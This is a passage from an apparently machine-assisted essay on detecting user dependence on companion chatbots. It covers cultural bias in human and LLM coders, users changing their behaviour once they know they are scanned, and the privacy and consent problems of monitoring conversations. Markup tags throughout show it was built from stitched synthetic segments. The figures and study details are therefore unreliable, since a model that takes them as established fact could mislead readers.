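Coders also need some idea of how people normally ask for help, which differs between cultures. Williamson argues that couples research treats White American styles of talk as the norm, and describes evidence that people in East Asian cultures often seek support without asking for it. They may spend time with someone close and never mention the problem. People may also hint at a complaint, or soften it by first remarking on how busy the other person has been.

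A woman in Osaka might tell a chatbot every evening what she cooked and never mention that she is lonely. She may be seeking comfort, but a coder who counts only requests for comfort would miss it. Codes for lost autonomy can lead to the opposite mistake. A man who won't accept a job until his parents approve might ask a chatbot how to raise it with them. A coder who thinks adults should decide such things alone might mark him as unable to make his own decisions, although he is following his family's normal practice.

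Observers can misjudge people from other groups even when the coding manual is sound. Baucom and colleagues cite the studies mentioned earlier, in which coders from an ethnic majority rated minority parents and children more harshly. In *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem*, observers judged that pairs of autistic adults disclosed less to each other and enjoyed themselves less than pairs of non-autistic adults did. These ratings may partly reflect what the observers expect an enjoyable conversation to look like.

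An LLM used as a coder can also have a bias toward directness. The manual in its prompt may describe directness as healthy, any labelled examples may contain the original coders' bias, and its training text includes many people's opinions about how relationships should work. That text also includes far more writing about Japanese manners than a typical American student has read, so the LLM might recognise a hint that the student would miss. But if the prompt defines support seeking as an explicit request, a model that follows instructions well will ignore the hint.

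Bias may also be harder to notice in an LLM than in a person. If one of four human coders grew up in Japan, that coder may disagree with the others about the woman in Osaka, and the team will discuss why. A company that uses one LLM for every language has no other coder's judgments to compare with the LLM's, and adding a second LLM may not help much because different LLMs tend to code alike.

Williamson advises researchers to reconsider the task, the coders and the coding scheme before they study a new population. For example, one team let Japanese couples choose their topic in private, because discussing personal problems with a researcher would have made them uncomfortable. Chatbot users already choose their own topics, so companies mainly need to adapt the coders and the coding scheme. People from each community should help write the borderline examples, not just check the finished labels.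 Researchers also need to retest the link between codes and well-being in new populations, because both Character.AI studies by Zhang and colleagues recruited only native English speakers in the United States, and companionship use may mean something different elsewhere.

### Knowing that someone is reading

People may behave differently when they know someone is watching, an effect called reactivity. It seems fairly mild in couples. Heyman cites two studies in which spouses reported relatively little self-consciousness during observation. He also notes that partners in Foster and colleagues' study judged each other's behaviour typical about half the time. When it wasn't typical, the partner had usually been more supportive and less undermining than normal.

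The couples' mild reaction is only weak evidence that chatbot users would react mildly to being scanned. Couples agree to let researchers with no power over them record one discussion, while a chatbot company may scan users' conversations continuously and can restrict their accounts. Participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study confided in chatbots partly because it felt private and free of judgment. If a company announces that it looks for dependence, some users will stop feeling that way.

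The people most worried about being flagged would have the most reason to change what they write, which could quickly make a detector less accurate. In the earlier example with a million users, the detector made 1,350 correct flags and 9,985 wrong ones. If a third of the correctly flagged people learned to avoid the phrases that set it off, correct flags would fall to 900 while wrong ones stayed the same, and precision would drop from 12% to 8%. The company might also see fewer flags and conclude that dependence was becoming less common. Other users might switch to an app that doesn't scan, or to an open model on their own computer.

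A company could measure this effect by staggering the announcement. If it told a random half of its users in March and the rest in April, it could compare how the two groups wrote during March. It would have to avoid acting on anyone's flags until everybody knew about the scanning.

### Privacy, consent and the case for monitoring

Participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study had told chatbots about psychiatric diagnoses, trauma and money problems. US confidentiality rules for therapists don't cover these conversations. Courts can subpoena them, and terms of service may let the company share them or use them to train models. Participants who understood this better were not reliably more careful. One reasoned that since companies would use her data anyway, she might as well get some advice in return. She seems to have resigned herself to the arrangement rather than consented to it.

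Scanning for dependence adds to the problem because it creates a new, sensitive record. When the nurse told a chatbot about her shifts, she didn't choose to have a company store a guess that she was unhealthily dependent on the chatbot. That guess could be wrong, leak or end up in a court case. Her conversations also contain details about colleagues who never agreed to any of this.

Researchers can collect chat transcripts with proper consent. In the Character.AI study, participants exported their chats with a browser extension that ran on their own computers, could delete anything before uploading the file, and received an extra $20. About 21% of the people who completed the survey donated their chats. The chats of the other 79%, and whatever the donors deleted, may include the conversations most useful for studying dependence. Missing these conversations is a real limitation, but taking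 chats without consent to avoid it would be hard to defend.

There is also a serious case for monitoring. People who drift into dependence may not realise it, so a service that waits for them to ask for help will miss many of them. The company also chooses the features that bring users back, such as having the chatbot keep asking questions after someone tries to leave. Several participants complained about this, and one had to tell a chatbot to shut up. Refusing to study the product's effects protects the company as well as its users' privacy.

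This argument best supports monitoring the product. A company can find out whether a new model leads to more exclusivity claims by counting them in a random sample of conversations from before and after the change, without recording who made them. Vecchione and colleagues similarly want to hold companies responsible for their designs and incentives, not only for individual replies or crises. Software still has to read private messages to make these counts, so users should know about them.

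Flagging individuals for dependence needs stronger consent. A company could let users switch on a weekly summary of their own patterns that only they can see. Relying on volunteers has a drawback, since the student might never switch it on. But requiring everyone to accept individual flags to use the service would be worse, because someone who can't afford a therapist and has no one else to talk to isn't really free to refuse.
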